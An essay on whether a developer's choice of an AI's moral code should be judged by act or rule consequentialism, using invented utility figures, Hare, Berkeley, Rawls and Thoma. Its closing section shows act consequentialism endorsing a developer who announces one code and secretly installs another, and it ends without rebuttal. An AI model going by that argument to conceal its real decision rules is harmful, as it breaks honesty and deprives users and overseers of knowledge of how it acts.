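# Choosing a Moral Code for an AI: Is the Choice Judged by Its Own Consequences or by Rules?

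## What are the two levels, and whose act is being judged?

A moral code for an AI system is a set of rules or dispositions that settles how the system will act, including when helping one person would leave another worse off. The developer, a person or organisation, chooses the system's first code, trains or programs the system to have it, and deploys the system. That choice is itself an act that can be judged right or wrong.

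Consequentialists, who think morality is fundamentally about producing good results, disagree about how a developer should choose an AI's moral code. Some think she should install whichever code will do the most good. Others think she should follow the rules that the best overall moral code contains for people who design moral codes. This is a special case of an older disagreement about human conduct, and most of the concepts used here come from that debate.

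### Act consequentialism and rule consequentialism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines a theory as consequentialist if it assesses acts, character traits, practices or institutions solely by the goodness of their consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, counts only welfare and gives equal-sized benefits the same weight no matter who receives them. Other versions also count equality, or give extra weight to the worse off. The dispute about developers arises under all of these theories, so a "unit of good" below can mean good as measured by any of them.

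Act consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have had better consequences. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. That code is called the ideal code, and it sets the standard whether or not anyone has adopted it. So act consequentialists judge an act directly by its consequences, while rule consequentialists judge whole codes by their consequences and then judge the act by the ideal code.

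A standard objection to the act version, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, shows the difference. Someone has made a promise, and breaking it would create slightly more well-being than keeping it, once all the effects are counted. Act consequentialism implies that keeping the promise is wrong. A rule consequentialist asks which rule about promises would do the most good if people generally accepted it. A rule that let people break promises for any slight gain would make promises nearly worthless, so the ideal code presumably has a stricter rule, which makes breaking this promise wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt introduced the labels "act" and "rule" utilitarianism in the late 1950s, but George Berkeley had the idea behind the rule version in 1712. He thought that the good of mankind should guide the framing of moral rules, while "our practice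 must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

Both definitions leave open whether "consequences" means what actually happens or what the evidence gives one reason to expect. The second reading uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of a result worth 5 and a 60 per cent chance of a result worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. Expected value is more useful to someone who still has to decide, as a developer choosing a code does.

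### What makes an act right, and how to decide what to do

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right or wrong. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to decide what to do. Act consequentialism, as defined above, is only a criterion of rightness. Consequentialists almost never advise people to work out the results of every option before acting, though newcomers tend to read the theory that way.

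Their reasons are themselves consequentialist. People often do not know what their options will lead to, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Hooker imagines a commuter who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy, and loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking in the meantime. People also miscalculate, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. A code also has expectation effects, which are changes in what people do because they know or guess which code an agent follows. If we all knew that our neighbours would steal, lie or break a promise whenever their own biased calculations favoured it, we would put a good deal of effort into protecting ourselves and hesitate to start anything that depended on another person's word.

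Act consequentialists therefore usually recommend living by rules. Hooker thinks the best procedure would prohibit assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying. It would require people to take special responsibility for their own children and friends and, more modestly, to do good for people in general. A rule about preventing disaster would override the rest. The special responsibility for children can be defended on impartial grounds. Parents will sometimes spend on their own children what would have helped strangers more, but there is, on the whole, less misery when every child has somebody in particular to look after it.

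Such a procedure will sometimes select an act that fails the act consequentialist's own criterion. In an example of Hooker's, an employee's boss asks whether she left work early yesterday. She did, but nobody saw her, and the truth will only annoy the boss and cause friction. The rules require honesty unless it would lead to disaster, which it won't here, so she tells the truth. A lie would have had better results. An act consequentialist therefore has to conclude that she acted wrongly even though she used the right method. A rule consequentialist can call her honest answer right, because he includes rules in the criterion as well as in the procedure.

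A person who lives by rules, or recommends them, could therefore hold either theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the combination of an act-consequentialist criterion with a rule-based procedure "partial rule-consequentialism". But the two theories differ over the criterion, so people who hold this combination are act consequentialists in the sense that matters here.

### One act of installing, many acts by the AI

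A person usually adopts a decision procedure and applies it herself, though parents and teachers influence her choice. With an AI system, the developer installs the moral code, and the system then acts on it repeatedly, mostly with no one from the developer present. So there are acts at two levels, and judging the developer's single act of installing the code does not settle how to judge any of the system's acts.

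Developers write, install and revise such codes. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document's content directly shapes the models' behaviour through training. They intend to revise it as their understanding improves. OpenAI reorganised its counterpart, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

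Ranking moral codes by their consequences is easily confused with installing one, which means giving it to an agent. Anyone can rank codes, including people who will never build anything. Askell and colleagues do some ranking when they compare clear rules with cultivated judgement. Rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and they make violations easier to spot, but they don't anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic concludes that it should rely mostly on judgement and keep a few absolute prohibitions. To conclude from such a ranking that the developer ought to install the top-ranked code, we also need a criterion of rightness for her act, and consequentialists disagree about which criterion is correct.

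Whether an AI follows rules is a question about the decision procedure inside the system, while the standard for judging its developer is a criterion of rightness for a human act. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, so there are four combinations. Each cell of the table gives the condition under which the developer's choice is right. The right-hand column refers to the designers' rules, the part of the ideal code that tells people how to write and install codes.

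| | Developer judged by act consequentialism | Developer judged by rule consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI follows rules** | Nothing else she could have done would have had better consequences than installing these rules. | The designers' rules allow her to install a rule-following code of this kind. |
| **The AI works out the best act case by case** | Nothing else she could have done would have had better consequences than installing a code that calculates. | The designers' rules allow her to install a code that calculates. |

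People overlook the top left and bottom right cells. An act consequentialist can build a strictly rule-bound machine, if such a machine does the most good. A rule consequentialist can build one that calculates consequences, if the best rules for designers permit it for the purpose at hand, as they might for a system that allocates ambulances and has no individual users to let down. Real codes do not always fit neatly into one row, because a model that relies on judgement, as Anthropic wants Claude to, need not be trying to maximise anything.

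A developer's aim can also differ from her system's code in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are instead to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models and from users, even where some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. That puts the models in the top row and leaves the column undecided. OpenAI's stated reason is that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom and does not want to adjudicate morality for everyone. Either kind of consequentialist could accept that reason, and so could people who are neither.

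Some evidence suggests that ordinary people also treat the machine and its makers differently. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting it would save the four but kill one miner on a side rail. Each participant read one version of the story. Of those asked what a repair robot should do, in a version that did not mention its programmers, 78.7 per cent thought it should divert the train. Of those asked what the company's engineers should program the robot to do, 65.3 per cent thought they should program it to divert the train.

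The gap is too large to put down to chance, but most of the drop came with the mention of the engineers. When participants still judged the robot but the story added that engineers had programmed it, the figure was 68.3 per cent. Making the engineers the object of judgement accounted for little of the drop. A survey also can't settle which standard is correct. This one is more useful for one of the explanations that Chen and Xie offer. Programming a robot for such a case turns a tragic exception into a standing policy for every later case, and some participants may have objected to the policy more than to the single rescue. Whatever one thinks of that objection, a developer who installs a moral code does decide many cases at once.

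### Two codes and their numbers

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer is choosing between two codes for an assistant that serves many users and whose acts also affect other people. Code L requires the assistant to favour the user assigned to it, except to prevent disaster. Code M requires it to do what is impartially best each time.

Over 1,000 decisions, L yields 1,000 units of good. M would select the same act in 990 of them. In each of the other 10, M's act is better by 5 units, for a total gain of 50. For example, the assistant might leave the last convenient appointment to a stranger who needs it more than its user does. But users who know that the assistant works this way withhold information from it, since what they tell it may count against them. This makes its help worse across all its decisions, for a total loss of 200 units. M therefore yields 1,000 +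 50 − 200 = 850 units, 150 less than L, even though ten of L's acts each forgo 5 units.

The lead comes entirely from an expectation effect. If the lost information were worth less than 50 units, M would win. Philosophers have disagreed about how strong such effects are in a society of people who calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi for the view that trust would break down, and Peter Singer and David Lewis for the view that it would not. The 200 units are therefore an assumption about a disputed point, and a developer with a real system would have to measure the actual effect.

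The loss also comes from the code and not from any one act, because users react to what they know or guess about how the assistant generally decides. A single departure from L that nobody noticed would gain 5 units and lose nothing. Each of the ten acts is therefore wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion, if the better act counts as available to a system built to follow L. Yet installing M to avoid those ten wrong acts would leave the world 150 units worse off.

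Most act consequentialists compare codes by the total value they produce rather than by the number of right acts, and Hooker thinks this is truer to the spirit of act consequentialism. Counting right acts would favor M, which produces 1,000 acts that are each the best available in their circumstances, over L, which produces 990. Hooker uses a starker pair to show what is wrong with counting this way. One procedure leads to 990 acts that are the best possible and 10 that are disastrous, while another leads to 1,000 acts that are all slightly less than the best. The second procedure may well produce more good, even though none of its acts is the best possible.

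The figures for L and M leave out internalisation cost, the cost of getting agents to learn and accept a rule. Including it can reverse a ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, a simple and undemanding Code A is worth *n* once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding Code B is worth *n* + 5. The cost of getting a new generation to internalise the code is 1 for A and 7 for B, so A ranks higher, with a total of *n* − 1 against *n* − 2. For humans, the cost rises with the number of rules, their complexity, and how much they require of people who naturally care most about themselves and those close to them.

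Teaching a moral code to an AI system differs from teaching one to people. A trained model may absorb a long and intricate code that no child could learn, and it has no family to favour. But training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. OpenAI lists several ways this happens, including that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of the Model Spec. Askell and colleagues worry about side effects on character. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts covering itself first. A comparison of codes should include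 these problems, whichever standard is then applied to the developer.

Codes L and M are easy to compare, but people can still dispute whether the developer's choice is right because no alternative would have had better consequences or because it complies with the rules for designers. The threat of regress is that someone must also select the rules for designers, and if that selection must follow rules too, the demand for further rules may never end. The threat of collapse is that the best rule for designers may be to install whichever code will do the most good, and then the two standards would require the same acts.

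## What does act consequentialism ask of the developer?

Installing a code is an act, and act consequentialists judge it as they judge any other. In practice, the developer should install the code whose installation has the highest expected value.

Installing a code has effects that the developer can miss if she only compares codes on paper. Training costs money and sometimes produces a system unlike the one she intended. She also has options that install no code, such as postponing the release or building a narrower product.

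If the developer can choose only between L and M, she should install L, which yields 1,000 units of good, while M yields 850. Installing M would be wrong even though M selects the best available act in each of its 1,000 decisions.

The figure of 850 assumes that users will withhold information. Suppose the developer isn't sure they will, and assigns probability *p* to the 200-unit loss and otherwise expects no loss. M's expected value is then 1,050 − 200*p*, which is higher than L's 1,000 whenever *p* is below one in four. A developer whose evidence puts the chance at one in ten should install M, with an expected value of 1,030. So act consequentialists don't always prefer machines that follow rules. They also have to admit that deception could be better than either option, since installing M and convincing users that it was L would yield 1,050 units for as long as users believed it.

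This verdict covers only the decision to install L. L's ten inferior acts may still be wrong, and the developer may still wonder whether to override L when one of these acts comes up. Derek Parfit raised the issue of whether such acts are wrong in the case of people who rightly acquire a disposition and then act on it.

### Why the best code to install often doesn't maximise

The usual consequentialist reasons for following rules apply only partly to an AI assistant. It can search and calculate faster than a person, but it has no information about how badly a stranger needs the last appointment unless somebody provides it. It has no children or salary to bias it, but training can bias it, for instance towards agreeing with the user.

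Expectation effects don't shrink as the machine gets better at calculating. M loses the 200 units because users withhold information, and they withhold it because M judges, correctly, that a stranger's need sometimes outweighs theirs. Rules can also do good apart from the acts they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shelly Kagan's suggestion that "merely thinking about a set of rules reassures people", and a user may be more at ease with an assistant that follows L even if no conflict with a stranger ever arises.

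The answer can differ from system to system. Hooker describes act consequentialism as individualist about decision procedures: each agent should have the procedure that will do the most good when that agent has it. A hospital's scheduling system, unlike a personal assistant, has no assigned user who might stop confiding in it. If patients tell it as much under M as under L, M keeps its gain of 50 units and the developer should install M. (Patients who know that the system ranks them by need may start to exaggerate, in which case she has a different loss to estimate.)

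### Who is the partial rule-consequentialist?

In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Brad Hooker calls the combination of an act-consequentialist criterion of rightness and a rule-based decision procedure "partial rule-consequentialism". A full rule-consequentialist also uses rules for the criterion of rightness and for deciding when blame and guilt are appropriate. The partial view leaves open how to decide when blame is appropriate.

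A developer who installs L because it does the most good is an act consequentialist, at least in her view of the machine. She need not decide by rules herself. She has months, a staff and test data, so the effort and time pressure that make calculation a poor method in daily life matter less to her, and she may well estimate the expected value of each candidate code. But if one code would sell better, she has a motive to overestimate the good it does, so she might do better to follow a rule, such as letting outsiders check her estimates.

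The assistant has a rule-based procedure, which is to favour its user except to prevent disaster, but it needn't have any view about what makes acts wrong. The label would fit the assistant too if the developer trained it to accept the act-consequentialist criterion. It would then believe that some of the acts it was disposed to perform were wrong.

Suppose the assistant books the last appointment for its user and a needier stranger goes without. Hooker thinks the most reasonable position for a partial rule-consequentialist is to blame agents when they break the recommended procedure, whether or not the act turned out for the best. The assistant followed its procedure, so he would blame nobody. Other partial rule-consequentialists ask only whether blame would do any good. Public anger over such bookings might push the developer to switch to M, a loss of 150 units, so they too would have reason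 not to blame anyone.

### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The best-known theory of this kind is R. M. Hare's, in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what Hare called the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they reason as act utilitarians, with as much information and as little bias as they can manage. They use critical thinking to choose which principles to cultivate and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need no intuitive principles, and a "prole" who could not think critically and would have to get his principles from other people. He thought we all resemble both to some degree.

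The developer seems to be in the critical role and the AI in the intuitive one, since she selects the principles and it applies them. L also fits the intuitive level, because "Favour your own client" is a principle for a role. Yahata notes in *An Introductory Study of the Problems of Judgment in Ethics (4)* that Hare placed principles common to particular roles, and principles personal to individuals, at that level.

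But in Hare's theory one person thinks at both levels. A woman whose promise to a colleague conflicts with her duty to a sick friend can step back, think critically, and revise her principles afterwards if they worked badly. An assistant that has only L's principles can't do this, and the developer isn't there to do it, so she has to foresee the conflicts and write the answers into the code, or give the system some capacity for critical thinking. Anthropic has moved towards the second option by relying mostly on Claude's judgement. A parent teaching a child is a closer parallel than a single adult, but parents expect the child to take over the critical thinking eventually, while the developer has to decide whether an AI system ever should.

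The analogy also breaks down because the two cases give different reasons for needing intuitive principles. Hare thinks we need them because we are short of time and information and deceive ourselves in our own favour. An archangel has none of these failings. Yet M already chooses as an archangel would, and it still loses 200 units because users react to knowing how it decides. An assistant with an archangel's abilities would foresee the loss, but no single choice about an appointment would prevent it. It could avoid the loss only by becoming a system that reliably followed L. So the developer may have reason to install L even if the machine reasons better than she does.

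Bernard Williams objected that Hare's two levels don't fit together in one mind. He thought that if someone comes to see her loyalty to her friends as a device for increasing the general good, she will find it hard to stay loyal in the same way. On his view, the system of thought Hare wants people to teach is unstable and certain to undermine itself. Sanford Levy replied in *Moral education* (1990) that there is reason to expect a great deal of stability, and the dispute continued in *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994).

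Dividing the levels between a developer and a machine removes the problem only if the machine never learns the developer's reasoning, which could weaken its loyalty to L. *Claude's Constitution* explains Anthropic's reasons, so models trained on it encounter the case for their own rules. A developer can at least test for this effect before release by having the system reason at length about why it has L and then checking whether it still follows L.

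### Would both kinds of utilitarian teach the same code?

Levy's reply to Williams is part of a larger argument about what act utilitarians should teach. The traditional view is that they should teach rules of thumb, which summarise what usually works best and which the pupil may break when that would do more good. Hare holds that they should instil deeper intuitions, so that the pupil feels reluctance and guilt about going against them. Levy argues that the traditional view has problems and that an act utilitarian ought to adopt a version of Hare's.

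The numbers for L and M support him in the case of machines, because L gives the higher total only if the assistant holds it as a firm disposition. If the developer taught L as a rule of thumb, the assistant would favour its user except when it calculated that something else was better. It would then make the same choices as it would under M. Users who understood this would withhold the same information as they would under M, and the total would fall from 1,000 to 850.

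Levy's later chapter "The educational equivalence of act and rule utilitarianism", in the collection *Morality, rules, and consequences* (2000), takes its title from the thesis that the two theories recommend teaching the same code. The basic case for this thesis starts from the fact that an act utilitarian regards teaching as an act, so she teaches whichever code will do the most good as a result, after subtracting the burden of teaching it. A rule utilitarian teaches the ideal code, the one that would do the most good if people generally accepted it, after the same subtraction. If people generally come to accept whatever they are taught, both utilitarians are maximising the same quantity.

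That condition holds for all the teachers of a generation taken together, but not for one parent, whose child will live among people with other codes. Even if it would be excellent for everyone to trust strangers completely, it might be a bad idea to teach this to one child in a town full of swindlers.

A developer is somewhere between the individual parent and the whole generation of teachers. The moral code she chooses goes into every copy of her system. If hers is the only system of its kind, then all such systems accept the code she installs, and the equivalence holds better for her than for any parent. If other companies' systems follow different codes, she is closer to the parent's position.

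The two theories can also recommend different codes because of the costs of teaching. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, Code B loses narrowly to Code A only because B costs 7 to teach to people. If a developer could train a model to follow B at a cost of 2, with A still costing 1, B would win by *n* + 3 to *n* − 1. An act-consequentialist developer would then install B. A rule consequentialist would agree only if he worked out a separate ideal code for machines instead of giving them the one that suits children. Even if both theorists install L, they can still disagree about its ten inferior acts, which the act consequentialist considers wrong and the rule consequentialist may not.

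### One choice that settles very many cases

People usually apply the act-consequentialist criterion to one decision at a time, such as whether to keep a particular promise. The developer applies it to the choice of a code, so her calculation covers all 1,000 of the assistant's decisions at once, and some risks look different as a result.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) describes what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that isn't morally responsible in its own right makes decisions on behalf of some human agent, and it is often unclear which one. It might act for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person who used to make the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control many machines at once. The answer determines whether a designer should frame the machine's decision as, for example, one driver's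 emergency or a policy for every car that runs the software.

Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The expected number of lives saved is higher at Accident 2, but Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. They would be showing risk aversion, a willingness to accept a lower expected value in return for less chance of a bad result. Someone might prefer a certain £100 to an even chance of £300 for a simpler reason, which is that the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. That reason doesn't apply to the rescue if every life counts equally.

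In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane and risk hitting one person at the roadside, or change lanes and risk a crash that would kill the two people in another car. For both examples, she compares a single decision with many independent repetitions.

| | Cautious option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| **Rescue, once** | Saves 1 for certain | 50% chance of saving 3 (1.5 expected) |
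| **Rescue, 100 times** | Saves 100 for certain | 150 expected, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100 |
| **Lane, once** | 0.3% chance of killing 1 (0.003 expected) | 0.1% chance of killing 2 (0.002 expected) |
| **Lane, 100,000 times** | 300 deaths expected | 200 deaths expected, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 |

Caution that seems reasonable in one emergency looks very harmful as a policy. Thoma concludes that a proxy for low-level agents will sometimes need to be risk-averse, while a proxy for high-level agents should be risk-neutral, judging options by expected value alone.

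An act consequentialist who uses expected value picks the riskier option in every row of the table, including the single cases, so the framing doesn't change her verdict. It does give her a reply to people who find expected value reckless. Their objection is reasonable when a coordinator faces the choice once in her career, but weaker when a developer's policy will almost certainly save more people.

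The reply depends on there being enough cases. Thoma also considers a version in which the gamble at Accident 2 has only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people. It then saves 1.02 people on average, still more than the one person saved by the cautious choice. But over 100 such accidents, always gambling has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people than the cautious policy, and it would take roughly 27,000 accidents to reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

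The cases must also be independent, as Thoma assumes, and this condition is hard to meet with machines. A hundred copies of one model may all misjudge the odds in the same way, whereas a hundred human coordinators make different mistakes. In the extreme case, a single hidden fact determines the outcome of every gamble, and the riskier policy has an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody. Its expected value is still 150 lives saved, but repeating the gamble no longer makes a total near 150 likely.

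An assistant can still take its user's attitude to risk into account. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that AI agents that represent their users should copy those users' risk attitudes, while developers should set or tightly constrain the risk attitudes of off-the-shelf tools. They imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and each diner has about a 50 per cent chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant.

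An assistant that took risks with Kate's evenings would soon lose her trust, and an act-consequentialist developer counts that loss among the consequences. The developer might therefore let users set the level of caution where the risk is their own, but set it herself for cars and rescue centres, where the risk falls on other people. Similarly, L makes the assistant the user's representative, but the developer selects L for its total over 1,000 decisions.

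Thoma thinks both answers to the proxy problem have drawbacks. People reasonably disagree about risk, which is a reason for companies to leave such choices to individuals, and it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a gamble she would have refused. But designers who defer to cautious users may knowingly accept more deaths overall. If designers take the high-level view instead, machines will make some choices that conflict with considered human judgement, and companies or governments will control matters that individuals used to decide. An act consequentialist can count that shift in control as a bad consequence, but she must weigh it against the number of lives saved rather than treat it as decisive in every case.

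### The developer really does bring about the adoption of her code

Thoma also observes that designers' decisions do in fact determine many lower-level choices. This suggests the strongest reason for judging the developer by act consequentialism. Rule consequentialists ask what would happen if people generally accepted a code, and critics have long wondered why this should matter to someone whose own act won't make it happen. Keeping a promise doesn't make your neighbours keep theirs, but a developer causes every copy of her system to have the code she chooses. She can therefore compare whole codes by the consequences of her own act, without imagining that anyone else accepts them. If the designers' rules required her to install M and she did, real people would be 150 units worse off, and it would be hard to explain to them why she had followed those rules.

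The developer still has to account for uncertainty about what her training will produce. Suppose an attempt to install L has a 10 per cent chance of producing an assistant that favours its user even when this leads to disaster, which lowers the value of the outcome by 2,000 units. The expected value of trying to install L is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (1,000 − 2,000), or 800. If she can install M reliably, she should install M, even though L is the better code when training succeeds.

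A rule consequentialist can accept these calculations but deny that they settle how to judge the developer. He would judge her by rules for designers in general, and she can't make those rules generally accepted by installing a code in her own system.

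## What does rule consequentialism ask of the developer?

A rule consequentialist who ranks moral code L above moral code M has not yet shown that the developer may install L in an AI. The ranking itself affects nobody, but installing L is an act, and rule consequentialists judge acts by the ideal code. So the developer may install L only if doing so complies with the ideal code's rules for designers.

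Hooker's theory ranks both codes for a machine, such as L and M, and codes for people, the best of which is the ideal code. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* defines the ideal code as the one with the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalise it. L could be the best possible code for an assistant and still not be part of the ideal code, which would instead tell the person choosing between L and M how to choose.

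Many of the ideal code's ordinary rules already apply to the developer. She mustn't lie or steal, and she must prevent disasters when she can. But these rules don't cover how thoroughly she should test a system, or whether she should publish a moral code that nobody has asked to see. Teaching everyone detailed rules about this would be wasteful, since few people will ever write a moral code for a machine. It would be better to follow the example of medicine, where doctors learn the detailed rules of their profession and patients learn roughly what to expect of doctors. The developers' rules would then be generally accepted if developers in general had internalised them and the public knew this.

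Hooker specifies new generations because people who already hold one moral code find it hard to unlearn. If a society has brought its members up to favour one religion, converting them to tolerance is harder than teaching tolerance to children, and he doesn't count the extra difficulty against tolerance. Similarly, if software companies are used to keeping their methods secret, the difficulty of breaking the habit doesn't count against a rule that requires openness.

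### Who frames the rules?

Talk of "framing" or "selecting" rules suggests that somebody frames or selects them. For Berkeley, the earliest rule consequentialist, that was God. In *Passive Obedience* (1712), Berkeley set out to prove that subjects must never rebel against the supreme power in their country, and he began by asking how anyone can discover the moral rules. He called God "the great Legislator of the World" and argued that because God is perfectly good and lacks nothing, his laws must aim at the good of his creatures, not his own. Since nobody has a claim to God's favour before there are laws to obey, the laws must aim at the good of all people in all nations and ages. God could have pursued this end by telling everyone to do whatever seems best for the public on each occasion, or by laying down fixed rules.

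Berkeley objected to deciding case by case partly because calculating the consequences is difficult and slow. He also thought deciding this way would leave people unable to judge one another. A man who committed perjury might have had good reasons that others couldn't see, because "Every Man's particular Rule is buried in his own Breast".

The objection about judging others applies to M. A user who loses an appointment to a stranger can't tell whether the assistant judged the case well, judged it badly or had some other aim. But she can't detect L much more easily, because she can't look inside the assistant to check for it. A fixed rule gives other people a standard only if they know what it is, and whether they know a machine's rule depends on the developer.

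In Berkeley's theory, God both ranks the rules and enacts them. For Berkeley, a rule is a law because God decreed it, not merely because it serves the public good. Alex Tuckness, in *Morality as Legislation*, finds the same way of thinking in John Locke, Francis Hutcheson and William Paley, among others. They asked which rules a benevolent lawgiver would choose, and they believed that such a lawgiver existed and had issued the rules. The secular rule utilitarians of the twentieth century kept this reasoning but had no lawgiver. Their ideal code is the one that would do the most good if people accepted it, and perhaps nobody has ever enacted it.

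Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, returned to the lawgiver, this time as a human official. He was defending utilitarianism against an objection about punishment, though he was not a utilitarian himself. In his example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting good people from bad people. The father's first answer is like a judge's, based on what J did and what the law says, while his second is like a legislator's, based on what a system of punishment will do for society. Rawls thought that utilitarian arguments apply to the legislator's decisions and that critics go wrong by applying them to the judge's.

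An assistant with L is in much the same position as the judge. When two people want the last appointment, it checks which of them is its user and whether disaster threatens, not which booking would do the most good. The developer has the legislator's job of deciding whether assistants should work this way. But Rawls lets utilitarian arguments settle which laws to have, and an act consequentialist could agree that the developer should choose a code the same way. Rule consequentialists go further and hold that the legislator must also follow rules when making law.

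### Is the developer a legislator?

Tuckness uses an example to show why this step is contentious. A legislator is considering a bill that would give immigration officials more latitude to grant asylum. She feels strongly about refugees from one civil war, but the law would cover applicants from every country. Officials would make mistakes in applying it, some might be biased, and some people would change their behaviour once they knew about it. She has to think about a general rule because her vote helps to enact one, and these consequences will actually follow if the bill passes.

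After the vote, a campaign contributor calls her to ask for help in winning a government contract. If legislators generally did such favours, the government would get worse value and the public would lose trust in it. But she is now deciding only about this one favour. Suppose the contributor would do the work reasonably well, and hardly anyone is likely to find out. Her favour won't cause other legislators to do the same, so a consequentialist might wonder why it matters what would happen if they did.

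A developer choosing between L and M is in a position like that of an actual legislator. Her code will take effect in a thousand decisions, training may distort it as officials may distort a law, and users will react to what they learn about it. Tuckness remarks that utilitarians can easily explain why an actual legislator should think like a legislator, and the same explanation applies to her. Her position differs in that a new statute is public, whereas she can install a code that nobody outside her company has read.

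A developer does not set the rules for how developers in general ought to behave. If she conceals the moral code she has chosen for an AI, or skips a test, other developers won't necessarily do the same. The rules for developers therefore bind her in the same way that the rule against favours binds a legislator who is asked for one. J. J. C. Smart called obedience in such cases "superstitious rule-worship", an objection that becomes pressing when the developer considers overriding the code she chose.

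Tuckness suggests that many people find the legislative way of thinking attractive even when they aren't legislating, because they believe they shouldn't do what they wouldn't want others to do. One way to test an act for this is to ask whether a general public rule would allow it. The developer presumably uses other companies' software and depends on what they say about it. She would object if they misled her for reasons that seemed good to them.

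### What the designers' rules would contain

Nobody has written down the ideal code, and deciding who should choose its rules for designers is a separate problem. But some of those rules are fairly easy to guess, because the usual consequentialist arguments for rules apply.

Developers should publish the codes they install. Suppose they could keep the codes private, and users thought there was a 50% chance that any given assistant had M. If people withhold information in proportion to their suspicion, they will withhold half as much as they would from an assistant known to have M. An assistant that actually had L would then yield 900 units instead of 1,000. Publishing a code also lets the people it affects point out mistakes in it. The rule could allow a developer to hold back details that would help people cheat, such as how a hospital's scheduling system spots patients who exaggerate their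 symptoms.

Developers should also test their systems. The developer who tries to install L has a 10 per cent chance of producing an assistant that favours its user even when this leads to disaster. Without a test, the expected value of trying was 800 units. Suppose a test would use up 20 units but reveal the failure, and she would then scrap the system, for a value of zero. The expected value would rise to 0.9 × 1,000 − 20, or 880. An act consequentialist would run this test too.

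But she would skip the test if, on her evidence, the chance of failure were 1 per cent, because the test would then save only 10 units on average and use 20. A rule that lets developers skip tests on these grounds is risky because they are likely to be optimistic about their own work. If systems fail 5 per cent of the time when developers put the chance at 1 per cent, a rule requiring everyone to test would save an average of 50 units per system and use 20.

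Bias is also the reason for a rule against favouring oneself. Hooker finds it striking that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. A developer who asks whether her assistant should steer users towards her company's products when they are about as good as the alternatives will probably conclude that it should. A flat ban on building in hidden advantages for her company is easier to obey, and easier for others to check, than permission to build them in whenever that would be best for everyone. The ban would still let her charge openly for the assistant.

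Finally, the rules need an exception for disasters. Berkeley thought moral prohibitions had no such exception. He argued that we don't expect God to suspend gravity when a prince on whom a kingdom depends falls over a precipice. But Hooker's rule about preventing disaster overrides the others. In his example, someone takes a car without the owner's permission because it is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to shut it down. A developer who learns that her assistant is helping someone poison a reservoir may likewise change its moral code at once and publish the change afterwards.

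The exception doesn't let her break rules whenever that would do slightly more good. Hooker argues that if two outcomes differ only slightly in value, either both are disasters or neither is. Giving ten appointments to needier strangers, at a gain of 5 units each, doesn't prevent a disaster unless the strangers are very ill, and in that case L would include an exception for them.

These rules restrict how the developer works, but not which code she chooses. Presumably the designers' rules also require her to choose one that she can reasonably expect to do a lot of good. If she publishes L, tests it and installs it, she complies with all of these rules and also does what act consequentialism requires.

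### Announcing L and installing M

The two theories give different answers if she can deceive her users, for instance by announcing L and secretly installing M. The number of units then depends on both the code the assistant has and the code users think it has. The figure of 800 is based on the assumption that when users withhold information, the loss is 200 whether the assistant has L or M.

| | Assistant has L | Assistant has M |
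|---|---|---|
| **Users believe it has L** | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| **Users believe it has M** | 800 | 850 |

M does 50 units better than L whatever users believe. If *p* is now the probability that users find out about the deception and start to withhold information, the expected value of deceiving them is 1,050 − 200*p*, the same formula as when the developer was unsure how users would react to M. So act consequentialism requires her to deceive people whenever *p* is below 0.25.

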